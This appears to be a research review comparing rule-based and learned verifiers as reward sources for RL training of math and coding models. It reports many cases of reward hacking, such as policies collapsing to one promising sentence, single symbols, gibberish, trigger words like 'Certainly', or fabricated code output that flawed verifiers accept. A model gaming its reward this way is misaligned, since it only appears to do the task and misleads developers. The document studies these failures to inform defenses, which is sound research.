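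A second reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, led to a more extreme result. It is designed to identify the first wrong step, so the researchers used its lowest score for any step as the reward. Within 100 training steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy wrote only one sentence, which promised to solve the problem step by step. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar collapse, but in their case the judge incorrectly accepted an empty response as matching the reference. Here the sentence contained no mathematical error, so the process reward model scored it correctly, and the collapse came from using the absence of errors as the whole reward.

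### Weak verifiers that policies did not exploit

Policies do not always learn to exploit a verifier that accepts degenerate answers in tests. In Huang and colleagues' probes, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted 23.6% of single symbols, yet a policy trained with it as part of a hybrid verifier showed no sign of reward hacking. Huang and colleagues also detected no hacking with general-verifier, although Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems.

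Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to find the weaknesses in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This fits the controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which the damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start of training. A policy trained on mathematical text might almost never leave its final answer blank. GRPO would then have nothing to reinforce, even if the verifier readily accepted blanks.

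The length of the run may matter too. The policy that did exploit the fine-tuned verifier trained for about 450 iterations before its reward diverged from the oracle reward. A run that ends without hacking may have ended too soon, or may have avoided it by chance, as with the five random seeds that did not collapse. The two verifiers' scores on the probes do not explain the difference in outcome, since they accepted single symbols at similar rates (29.5% and 23.6%). But these rates are averages over several symbols, and the fine-tuned verifier may have accepted one of them much more often.

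Probes can also miss weaknesses that emerge in training. Before their training runs, Tiwari and colleagues ran an automated search for text that would raise a reward model's score for flawed solutions. The search raised the average score of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B from 0.237 to 0.954 but lowered that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Qwen model was more robust by this test, yet it was the one that gave a perfect reward to a policy that had stopped doing mathematics. The policy earned that reward by leaving out the solution, which the search didn't test because it only added text to flawed solutions.

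## What happens when the same policy is trained with each kind of reward?

The most direct way to compare verifiers is to train the same policy on the same problems several times, changing only the verifier. Few researchers have done this because a single run can occupy dozens of GPUs for days. In most published runs on ordinary math problems, a learned verifier improved benchmark accuracy by about one to two points over a rule-based checker alone. The gain was much larger on problems whose answers are long expressions. However, two learned verifiers produced clearly worse policies than Math-Verify, a rule-based checker.

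### A second verdict on Math-Verify's rejections

Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. One run used Math-Verify alone, while the others used hybrid verifiers that ran Math-Verify first. The researchers removed the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point, so the policy was fairly free to drift towards whatever the verifier accepted.

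For the learned part, they tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, general-verifier, and their own fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model. The original DeepSeek model had no special training as a verifier, but it was the most accurate model of its size on DeepScaleR answers. They then repeated some runs on Skywork-OR1, a dataset on which Math-Verify rejects more correct answers. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and the 2024 AIME.

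| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained policy) | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| Math-Verify, then DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3% | – |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% |
| Math-Verify, then the fine-tuned DeepSeek model | 55.6% | 55.5% |

Reinforcement learning on DeepScaleR with Math-Verify alone added 14 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on a learned verifier. Adding the untrained DeepSeek model raised the score another 2.3 points. Huang and colleagues compare these results with SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier model trained from the same base on a tenth as much data, with easier problems. SimpleRL-Zoo averaged 53.2%, so the larger and harder dataset added only 1.8 points when Math-Verify provided the reward. They conclude that false negatives had kept the policy from making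 full use of the harder problems, and report that longer training did not close the gap between the two verifiers.

Recovering more false negatives did not clearly bring a larger gain, although it should have if this recovery explains the gain. In the static evaluation, the hybrid with general-verifier accepted about 99% of correct answers and the hybrid with the DeepSeek model about 96%, but the two policies finished within 0.3 points of each other. Math-Verify rejected 12% of correct answers on Skywork-OR1 and 6% on DeepScaleR, yet adding general-verifier improved results by about two points on both. However, the static evaluation used responses from a much stronger model, so it may not reflect how often the checker rejected this policy's correct answers.

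### How much of a two-point gain could be chance?

Huang and colleagues report one result for each combination of verifier and dataset. Each run used roughly 2,300 GPU-hours, so repeats would take a lot of compute. Without repeats, it is hard to know how much the average would change with a different random seed.

Judging by the individual benchmarks, chance seems to play a considerable part in these results. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and math problems, adding general-verifier raised accuracy by 5.5 points when the policy was trained on DeepScaleR but lowered it by 3.3 points when the policy was trained on Skywork-OR1. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with DeepScaleR and raised it by 4.0 points with Skywork-OR1. Averaging over six benchmarks cancels some, but not necessarily all, of this variation.

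The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. In the table, all three math runs in which the policy did not exploit the hybrid beat Math-Verify alone, by 1.9 to 2.3 points. These comparisons are not fully independent, because the two on DeepScaleR use the same Math-Verify run as their baseline. If that run scored low by chance, both gains are too large.

The researchers also report the best checkpoint of each run. If they chose it by its benchmark scores, the reported scores are somewhat too high, especially for runs whose accuracy fluctuated a lot. Reporting the best checkpoint also hides most of the damage when a policy collapses late in training. For example, the fine-tuned verifier's 55.6% on DeepScaleR comes from the best checkpoint, and the policy was much worse by the end of that run.

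The policies trained with hybrid verifiers scored higher even though the benchmark grading probably put them at a disadvantage. The evaluation script builds on the Qwen-Math code, which compares answers by rules. A hybrid verifier can reward a correct answer written in notation that the rules do not recognize, but the evaluation would count the same answer as wrong.

### A more accurate verifier with worse results

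In the static evaluation, the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the DeepSeek model it came from. As part of a hybrid, it raised recall on all responses from about 96% to 97% without lowering precision.

During training on DeepScaleR, the reward from this hybrid rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the oracle reward did not. Near the end of the run, the oracle reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to answer with single symbols and gibberish. The untrained DeepSeek model, which had lower recall, did not cause the two rewards to diverge.

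The same thing happened on Skywork-OR1, where training reward and oracle reward diverged at about step 400 of 700. Even the best checkpoint scored 3.2 points below the policy trained with Math-Verify alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, a general science dataset where Math-Verify accepts only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid with general-verifier beat Math-Verify alone by 3.6 points on a science benchmark. But the hybrid with the fine-tuned verifier left the policy slightly worse than before training.

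The policy exploited the verifier in all three runs, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also did three runs with General-verifier on the same datasets and found no exploitation. The two verifiers are the same size and both write out their reasoning, so neither feature alone made a verifier exploitable in this setting.

It is less certain that fine-tuning was the cause, because the two versions of the DeepSeek model also had different prompts, and only the fine-tuned version's included the original problem. General-verifier also received the problem and was not exploited, so including it does not always make a verifier exploitable. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning would require training a policy with each version of the model under the same prompt.

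Huang and colleagues also trained a policy on DeepScaleR with xVerify-3B, the larger of the discriminative verifiers that had resisted their probes. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 21.7% at step 550, compared with 15.3% for the best checkpoint with Math-Verify alone and 20.4% with the untrained DeepSeek model.

The small gap between the rewards is weaker evidence than it looks. xVerify learned from GPT-4o, which also supplied the oracle reward, so both might accept the same wrong answers. The AIME result helps rule this out, since a program can reliably grade its integer answers. But this is a single run that continued for only about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier failed.

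All these learned verifiers judged only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. A policy that solved a problem and wrote the answer in ordinary notation was rewarded regardless of what the learned verifier would have decided. Having this dependable way to earn rewards by solving problems may have reduced the advantage of exploiting the learned verifier. The runs therefore cannot show what would happen if the same models judged every response.

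### How false negatives waste training

Xu and colleagues looked more closely at how rejecting correct answers affects training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, on 5,000 difficult problems from Big-Math, using the Prime checker for rewards. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 128 problems, and training went through the whole set 12 times. Two language models judged the responses again afterwards to find what the checker had missed, without changing the rewards.

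They measured what they call prompt efficiency, the share of problems in a batch that can teach the policy something:

η = 1 − P(p = 0) − P(p = 1)

Here p is the fraction of a problem's eight responses that the verifier accepts. When p is 0 or 1, the responses provide no training signal.

Early in the training of Qwen2.5-7B, the checker marked every response wrong for half of the problems. According to the language models, only 35% of the problems had no correct response. In a batch of 128 problems, the checker would therefore mark 64 as complete failures, although about 19 of them had at least one correct response. The computing time spent on those 19 groups, or about 150 responses, would be wasted. The policy could only just solve these problems, so it had the most to learn from them.

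So many complete losses would be surprising if the checker's mistakes were independent. Suppose that a group has two correct responses and the checker rejects each with a probability of 20%. Independent mistakes would remove both only 4% of the time. In practice, mistakes within a group tend to coincide. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures within groups of eight. With that correlation, the chance of losing both correct responses is

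0.2² + 0.53 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.125

or about one in eight. Gupta and Joshi caution that part of the correlation may reflect how difficult the problems are.

Prompt efficiency does not measure all the harm that false negatives do. When a verifier rejects one response in a group of eight correct ones, the group counts as informative, although it only teaches the policy to avoid a correct answer. The false negatives may therefore still have been harmful later in training, even though the gap in prompt efficiency between Prime and the language models had narrowed. They affected about 20% of responses on average throughout training.

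Xu and colleagues also report that the share of problems with at least one false negative rose steadily, to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They suggest that the policies were exploring more varied ways of writing answers. They may be right, but the share is cumulative, so it would have grown as the policies reattempted each problem even if their notation had never changed.

False negatives were probably more common than they would be in an ordinary training set, because the researchers selected problems on which other models had low recorded success rates. A low rate can mean that a problem is hard or that a program has trouble recognizing its answer. The figure of 15% of problems per batch therefore applies to a difficult selection from one dataset.

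### A theorem about the size of updates

Xu and colleagues also present a theorem that false negatives slow learning. It concerns a quantity they call step-wise learnability,

Dₖ = KL(πₖ₋₁ ‖ πₖ)

where πₖ₋₁ and πₖ are the policy before and after an update. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so Dₖ is large when an update changes the policy a lot. The theorem compares a run with true rewards to a run in which the verifier rejects some correct answers. It concludes that Dₖ is larger with true rewards at every step.

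The result rests on two stated assumptions, that the success rate with true rewards rises at every step and that it never doubles in a single step. The researchers also assume that the definition of a false negative implies that the success rate with true rewards is always higher than the rate the faulty verifier records.

These conditions do not guarantee the conclusion. In the theorem's mathematical model, updates only move probability between accepted and rejected responses, so Dₖ depends only on the success rates before and after the update. Suppose that true rewards raise the success rate from 30% to 35%, while faulty rewards raise the recorded rate from 20% to 25%. All the conditions hold, but Dₖ is 0.0056 with true rewards and 0.0070 with faulty ones, because a five-point rise is a larger relative change from 20% than from 30%. The printed proof also relies on an unstated assumption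 that the gap between the two success rates stays constant between steps, and it omits the second-derivative terms from one equation without explanation.

Even a sound version of the theorem would have limited practical meaning, because a large change to the policy is not always an improvement. For example, the policy that Zhao and colleagues saw collapse into two-word answers had moved unusually far from its starting point. The measurements are good evidence that false negatives slow training, even without the theorem.

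### What TinyV added

To recover the lost rewards, Xu and colleagues built TinyV by fine-tuning a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters. TinyV receives the problem, the reference answer and the policy's extracted answer, and outputs True or False without written reasoning. Some of its training examples used real answers that Prime had rejected, labelled by language models. Others used invented answers, which a larger model produced by rewriting answers in other notation or as numerical approximations. The researchers collected 638,000 examples and trained TinyV on 159,000 of them, half labelled True and half False.

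During reinforcement learning, TinyV checked only the answers that Prime had rejected. The researchers also built a version of TinyV that writes an analysis before its verdict. Policies trained with the two versions performed about equally well, but training took 53.7 hours with the analysis and 18.7 hours without it.

They trained the same two Qwen policies as before on 5,000 Big-Math problems, this time chosen because they were known to produce false negatives. For comparison, they used Prime alone to train each policy on 5,000 DeepScaleR problems, whose answers are mostly plain numbers or other simple expressions. One of the tests was HardVerify-Math, a benchmark they had built from 250 problems on which Prime had rejected at least one correct answer. One problem is to decide whether a stopped clock or a clock that is a minute slow shows the correct time more often. The reference answer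 is a full sentence, and a model had answered "stopped".

| Policy | Training problems and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math, Prime then TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math, Prime alone | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR, Prime alone | 53.0% | 72.6% | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math, Prime then TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |
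| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math, Prime alone | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR, Prime alone | 55.8% | 78.0% | 56.6% | 36.1% |

With TinyV, the average over the four tests was 2.6 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of both gains came from HardVerify-Math; on the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The AMC scores correspond to 83 problems, so the differences with TinyV on that test were a gain of four problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a loss of one for Qwen2.5-7B.

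The tests also had different graders. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, since the benchmark consists of problems on which Prime fails, while Prime graded the other three. TinyV's advantage is large on HardVerify-Math and small on the tests Prime graded. Training with TinyV may have taught the policy to solve more problems with complicated answers, which are common in HardVerify-Math. It may also have left the policy freer to write correct answers in forms that Prime rejects, in which case the other tests understate its ability. Or the policy may have learned to write answers that language models accept too readily, since TinyV was trained on language models' verdicts. People could settle much of this by grading Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the 25 or so additional HardVerify-Math problems it appears to solve after training with TinyV.

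The results show no sign that either policy exploited TinyV. Accuracy on the Prime-graded tests held up, and it would have fallen if the policies had stopped writing real answers. However, training lasted only about 470 steps (twelve passes through 5,000 problems in batches of 128), which is about how long exploitation took to appear with the fine-tuned verifier on DeepScaleR. The two experiments used different batch sizes and penalties, so their step counts are only roughly comparable.

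The choice of training problems also mattered. With Prime as the only verifier, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.6 points higher on HardVerify-Math after training on Big-Math than after training on DeepScaleR. Half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, which probably explains part of the difference. The result still supports the concern that a policy trained only on easily checked answers gets too little practice with other kinds.

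### Numbers compared with matrices, sets and equations

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* provides the clearest evidence on when the choice of verifier matters. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on two datasets, using three verifiers for each. One dataset, DeepScaleR, has mostly numerical answers. The other, the Principia Collection, which they created, contains about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions.

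All six runs used GRPO for up to 1,000 steps, with 32 responses to each problem. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using validation problems separate from the tests. They then averaged accuracy over eight tests: four that required mathematical objects as answers, two multiple-choice tests, and two AIME papers.

| Training problems | Verifier | AIME 2024 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
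| None (the untrained policy) | – | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| DeepScaleR | Math-Verify | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| DeepScaleR | general-verifier | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| DeepScaleR | GPT-OSS-120B | 24.2% | 30.5% |
| Principia Collection | Math-Verify | 5.5% | 16.3% |
| Principia Collection | general-verifier | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| Principia Collection | GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7% | 31.8% |

On DeepScaleR, the average score varied by less than two points across rewards, and nearly half of GPT-OSS-120B's advantage over Math-Verify came from one of the eight tests. General-verifier improved on Math-Verify by 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues had found a 2.0-point gain with the same learned verifier and dataset, but a different policy and different tests. Both teams thus found that a learned verifier helps slightly when answers are mostly numbers. For many developers, a gain this small would not justify the extra computation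 and the risk that the policy will exploit the verifier.

On the Principia Collection, the policies trained with the best and worst verifiers were 22 points apart. With Math-Verify, the policy improved by only 3 points on average, and its AIME accuracy fell by more than half. A checker that misses most correct answers gives the policy little to learn from, and the few answers it rewards may come disproportionately from problems with unusually simple answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, the policy did slightly better on average than any policy trained on DeepScaleR, although half of the tests required the kind of answer it had been trained to give. A developer who relied on Math-Verify would have concluded that these problems were poor training data.

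The policy trained with general-verifier scored lower than the untrained policy and got almost no AIME problems right. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and kept the best, so the damage probably began early. They conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. But Math-Verify's verdicts matched human judgments far less often on the researchers' test of difficult answers, and the policy trained with it still did better, so imperfection alone does not explain the difference.

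The kind of error each verifier made is a better explanation. The published precision and recall for that test imply that general-verifier and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted 69 correct answers, but general-verifier also accepted 14 wrong ones and GPT-OSS-120B only two. The untrained policy could solve few problems of this kind, so it would have lost few rewards for correct answers by switching to incorrect ones that the verifier accepted. Zhao and colleagues had already found that general-verifier accepted some empty responses most of the time. The published scores do not show whether the policy was exploiting such a weakness, and they are also compatible with other kinds of damage, such as learning from rewards that were too often wrong. An oracle reward or a sample of the policy's responses would show whether it was exploiting the verifier.

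General-verifier had caused no problems in the three runs by Huang and colleagues, where Math-Verify judged each answer first. The Principia runs appear to have used each verifier on its own, which may have contributed to the failure. That cannot be the whole explanation, because general-verifier also worked without a rule-based checker on DeepScaleR. On the Principia Collection, a rule-based checker that ran first would have recognized only some of the correct answers, so a hybrid would have given the policy fewer rewards for correct answers than it does on problems with numerical answers.

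GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage over the other verifiers because it had also written the problems and their reference answers. It solved each problem eight times, and the researchers kept the problem if GPT-OSS-120B judged that at least five of the answers agreed. A policy trained on its verdicts therefore learned partly to reproduce its answers, including any mistakes it made consistently. OpenAI's o3 graded the tests that required mathematical objects, and it might share some errors with GPT-OSS-120B, which is also an OpenAI model. The AIME tests avoid this problem because their answers are integers, and the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B did far better than the other two on those tests as well.

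### Comparisons that include a neural reward model

The studies of hybrids don't test reward models that score without a reference answer, the kind whose failures DeepSeek had described, but another experiment in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* does. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with Math-Verify, an 8-billion-parameter neural reward model that gives a single score, or a 32-billion-parameter language model that writes out its reasoning and compares several responses before scoring them. They also varied the training problems and, in some runs, showed the 32-billion-parameter model the reference answer.

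Rewards from the language model produced the most accurate policies on average across five math benchmarks. Their lead was largest after training on problems whose answers are hard to check by rules, as in the Principia runs. The comparison doesn't isolate which of the language model's features was responsible, since it was four times the size of the neural reward model, reasoned before scoring, and had been trained by the researchers to judge responses from the same policy it would reward.

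Training on the policy's own responses seems to matter. The researchers report that a language model trained this way gave better results than either GPT-OSS-120B with a prompt alone or a model trained on responses from elsewhere. This qualifies their advice to prefer general-purpose models over fine-tuned verifiers, since the fine-tuned verifier that failed on the Principia Collection had learned from different problems and policies.

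### Would other policies respond in the same way?

These comparisons used policies from Alibaba's Qwen family, except for some runs with the 32-billion-parameter judge, which used policies based on Meta's Llama. Qwen models may be unusually tolerant of bad rewards, and some improve on math benchmarks even when the rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B learned almost as well when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. If this difference holds generally, the choice of verifier may matter more for other policies than the one- or two-point differences on ordinary problems suggest.

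The policies were also small and are now old. A stronger policy might benefit more from a second verifier, since Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify misses more of a strong model's correct answers. But it might also find weaknesses in that verifier that these policies did not. Nobody has published the same comparison with a current frontier model as the policy, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

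## Which does more harm, rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones?

Adding a learned verifier to a rule-based checker usually removes some false negatives and introduces some false positives, so its value depends on which error does more harm. If errors are random, both kinds mostly slow learning, and false positives do more harm than false negatives only on problems the policy usually gets wrong. If errors follow a pattern, false positives can stall training or ruin the policy, while the policy can often learn to avoid false negatives.

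### If errors were random

The simplest model of a faulty verifier assumes that it errs by chance. It accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, whatever the answer looks like. On average, a wrong answer then earns a reward of a, and a correct answer earns 1 − b. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

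expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

Every response receives the first term, a, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. This leaves the gap in expected reward between correct and wrong answers, J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often.

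Gupta and Joshi quote MATH-500 error rates for two verifiers from Cai and colleagues. These rates give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker (1 − 0 − 0.104) and about 0.50 for the LLM verifier (1 − 0.336 − 0.162). Both values are positive, so this theory predicts that a policy would learn from either verifier, but more slowly than from a perfect one.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the slowdown depend on how often the policy succeeds. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by

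J / σ, with σ = √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The table applies this formula to the MATH-500 error rates and gives the result as a percentage of the gap with a perfect verifier. It assumes groups large enough for chance to average out.

| Share of responses that are correct | Rule-based checker | LLM verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 31% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
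| 90% | 68% | 37% |

On a problem the policy rarely solves, the checker's false negatives hardly weaken the signal, because GRPO gives a larger advantage to the few correct answers that the checker accepts. The LLM verifier's false positives do much more damage there, because nine in ten responses are wrong and each has a one-in-three chance of a reward. On a problem the policy nearly always solves, false negatives become more harmful, because most responses are correct and those that are rejected get a large negative advantage. If two verifiers have the same J, but one makes only false positives and the other only false negatives, then by the formula the false positives do more harm below a success rate of 50% and less above it.

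### Learning, drift or collapse

Rad and colleagues used this gap to predict a whole training run. If p is the probability that the policy answers a given problem wrongly, the simplest version of their equation is

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Among verifiers with a positive J, noise changes the speed of learning but not the eventual result, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate".

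They tested the prediction on Python programming problems by randomly changing the verdicts of a set of unit tests. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for 1,410 steps, with eight responses per problem and no penalty for moving away from the original policy. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the policy solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
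|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | – | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results support the prediction about the sign of J. A policy could learn from a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost nearly all its ability when J was only slightly below zero. The claim that noise does not affect the final result has less support, because every noisy run ended below the clean one. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up. Their theory also predicts a permanent loss if the developer penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, which is closer to the starting point when the signal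 is weaker.

With J at 0.3, the policy did better with only false negatives (16.0%) than with only false positives (14.6%). Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous, and say this fits their analysis of how quickly the last errors disappear. But that analysis favours the opposite result. It predicts that over training time t, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only 1/t if there are some.

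The formula for J/σ explains the result better, because this policy was far from the final stage of learning. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap between correct and wrong responses is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. Sampling responses in groups of eight narrows this difference. If every problem were equally hard, about 73% of the groups in the false-negative run would contain no accepted response and so give no learning signal. Allowing for that reduces the false-negative run's advantage from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.25, which is still consistent with that run doing better.

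If this explanation is right, false negatives should do more harm on tasks that the policy mostly solves. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides mixed evidence from two policies that both learned to do arithmetic well. OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% accuracy with an exact verifier, 87.4% with one that randomly accepted half of wrong answers, and 80.0% with one that randomly rejected half of correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B did slightly worse with the false positives (82.2%) than with the false negatives (84.1%), although both results were close to the 85.6% it reached with an exact verifier.

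### How much noise can a policy tolerate?

Some policies learn despite heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. J was only 0.2 in that run. With half of the questions reversed, J is 0, and the policy did not learn, as the theory predicts. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B with 30% reversed does not fit the theory, which predicts slower learning, not collapse, at the resulting J of 0.4.

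The harm also depends on whether the errors affect whole groups or single responses. Plesner and colleagues trained policies on programming problems. When they reversed every verdict in up to 15% of groups, the best validation reward stayed within two points of the clean run, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that reversing every verdict in a group of wrong responses gives them all the same reward, which has no effect on the policy, while reversing only one gives that wrong response a very large advantage.

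Training with a verifier that has natural errors can also make a policy worse even when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi report that Yan and colleagues found that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62, well above the level at which the theory predicts harm.

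Cai and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for math. They trained four policies on DeepScaleR, once with a rule-based checker and once with an LLM verifier as the only source of reward. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | LLM verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
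| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |

The rule-based checker, which errs mainly by rejecting correct answers, produced the better policy in all four cases. The LLM verifier improved three policies by less and made the fourth, the Llama policy, worse. If this was the verifier with a J of about 0.50 on MATH-500, slower learning cannot explain why the Llama policy fell below its starting point. But the verifier probably judged answers without a reference answer, so the comparison may overstate the harm from a learned verifier that has one.

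Cai and colleagues also simulated errors that depended on how the policy wrote its answer. The false-positive rate was always 20%, while the false-negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, such as decimals or answers without a box. J was therefore 0.75 or 0.35. Even so, without correction for the errors, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. The formula for J assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Cai and colleagues show that when errors also depend on other features of the response, the update contains an extra term, the covariance between the verifier's errors and those features. This term can move the policy in a different direction from correctness.

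### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on other features of the question or response, such as a word or format. During training, a policy can learn habits that trigger or avoid systematic errors, but it can't change how often random errors occur except by changing whether its responses are correct.

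To compare the two kinds of error, they used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always check the answer and they could measure every error exactly. They then built flaws into the program. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for up to 500 steps, with four responses to each problem, and tested the models on 500 new sums.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
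|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response contains `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response lacks `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |

The two trigger words had different effects because the policies learned different behaviour along with them. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution. Once it did so every time, the verifier accepted every response, and accuracy stopped improving. The policy rewarded for "python" learned to write code and make up the code's output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054. Training reinforced this habit until the policy could rarely add correctly.

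Measuring these flaws before training can understate their harm, because training makes the trigger more common and so raises the false-positive rate. If only a few wrong responses contain the trigger at first, the false-positive rate is close to zero and J is close to 1, so the theory of random errors predicts nearly normal learning. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. It also accepted every correct answer, so J was then close to 0, and learning stalled.

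Lowering a verifier's false-positive rate can make the trained policy less accurate. Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted approximate answers within a range around the correct one, then removed the half of the range on one side of the correct answer. The initial false-positive rate fell, but the policies, especially OLMo3-7B, ended up less accurate, probably because rewarding approximate answers on only one side taught them to guess consistently too high or too low.

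This experiment also tested the tolerance of 0.0001 that let one of Xin's checkers accept 10,001 for 10,000. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with that tolerance, its accuracy stalled, and with larger tolerances it collapsed. Small approximation errors can therefore affect training, although every answer in this task was a long decimal.

### Which triggers are dangerous?

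To predict the damage before training, Egashira and colleagues measured how often the policy already used a trigger and whether responses containing it tended to be correct. For the second measure, which they call conditional advantage, they scored responses with the exact verifier, calculated each response's advantage within its group, and averaged the advantages of those that contained the trigger. A positive average means that the trigger tends to appear in correct solutions.

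They then trained about 60 policies, each with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show how the two measures interact. The last column gives the share of responses that were really correct at the end of the run.

| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
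| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The most destructive phrase, "reason step by", was common and had a negative conditional advantage. The policy rewarded for it learned to repeat its instructions without answering. Phrases that tended to appear in correct solutions caused a plateau, because the policy could use them on every problem and still do the arithmetic. "Let me verify" did little harm. It was less common and tended to appear in wrong solutions, so the rewards for correct answers made it rarer before the policy could learn to exploit it.

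Gupta and Joshi describe the damage as following the product of these two measures, but the results for the four phrases do not fit this closely. The product for "reason step by" (−0.017) is only about twice that for "let me verify" (−0.008), yet one policy collapsed and the other learned almost normally. Egashira and colleagues treat the measures as separate factors, which fits these results better. They chose phrases that appeared in 5 to 15% of responses, so the experiment gives little evidence about very rare triggers.

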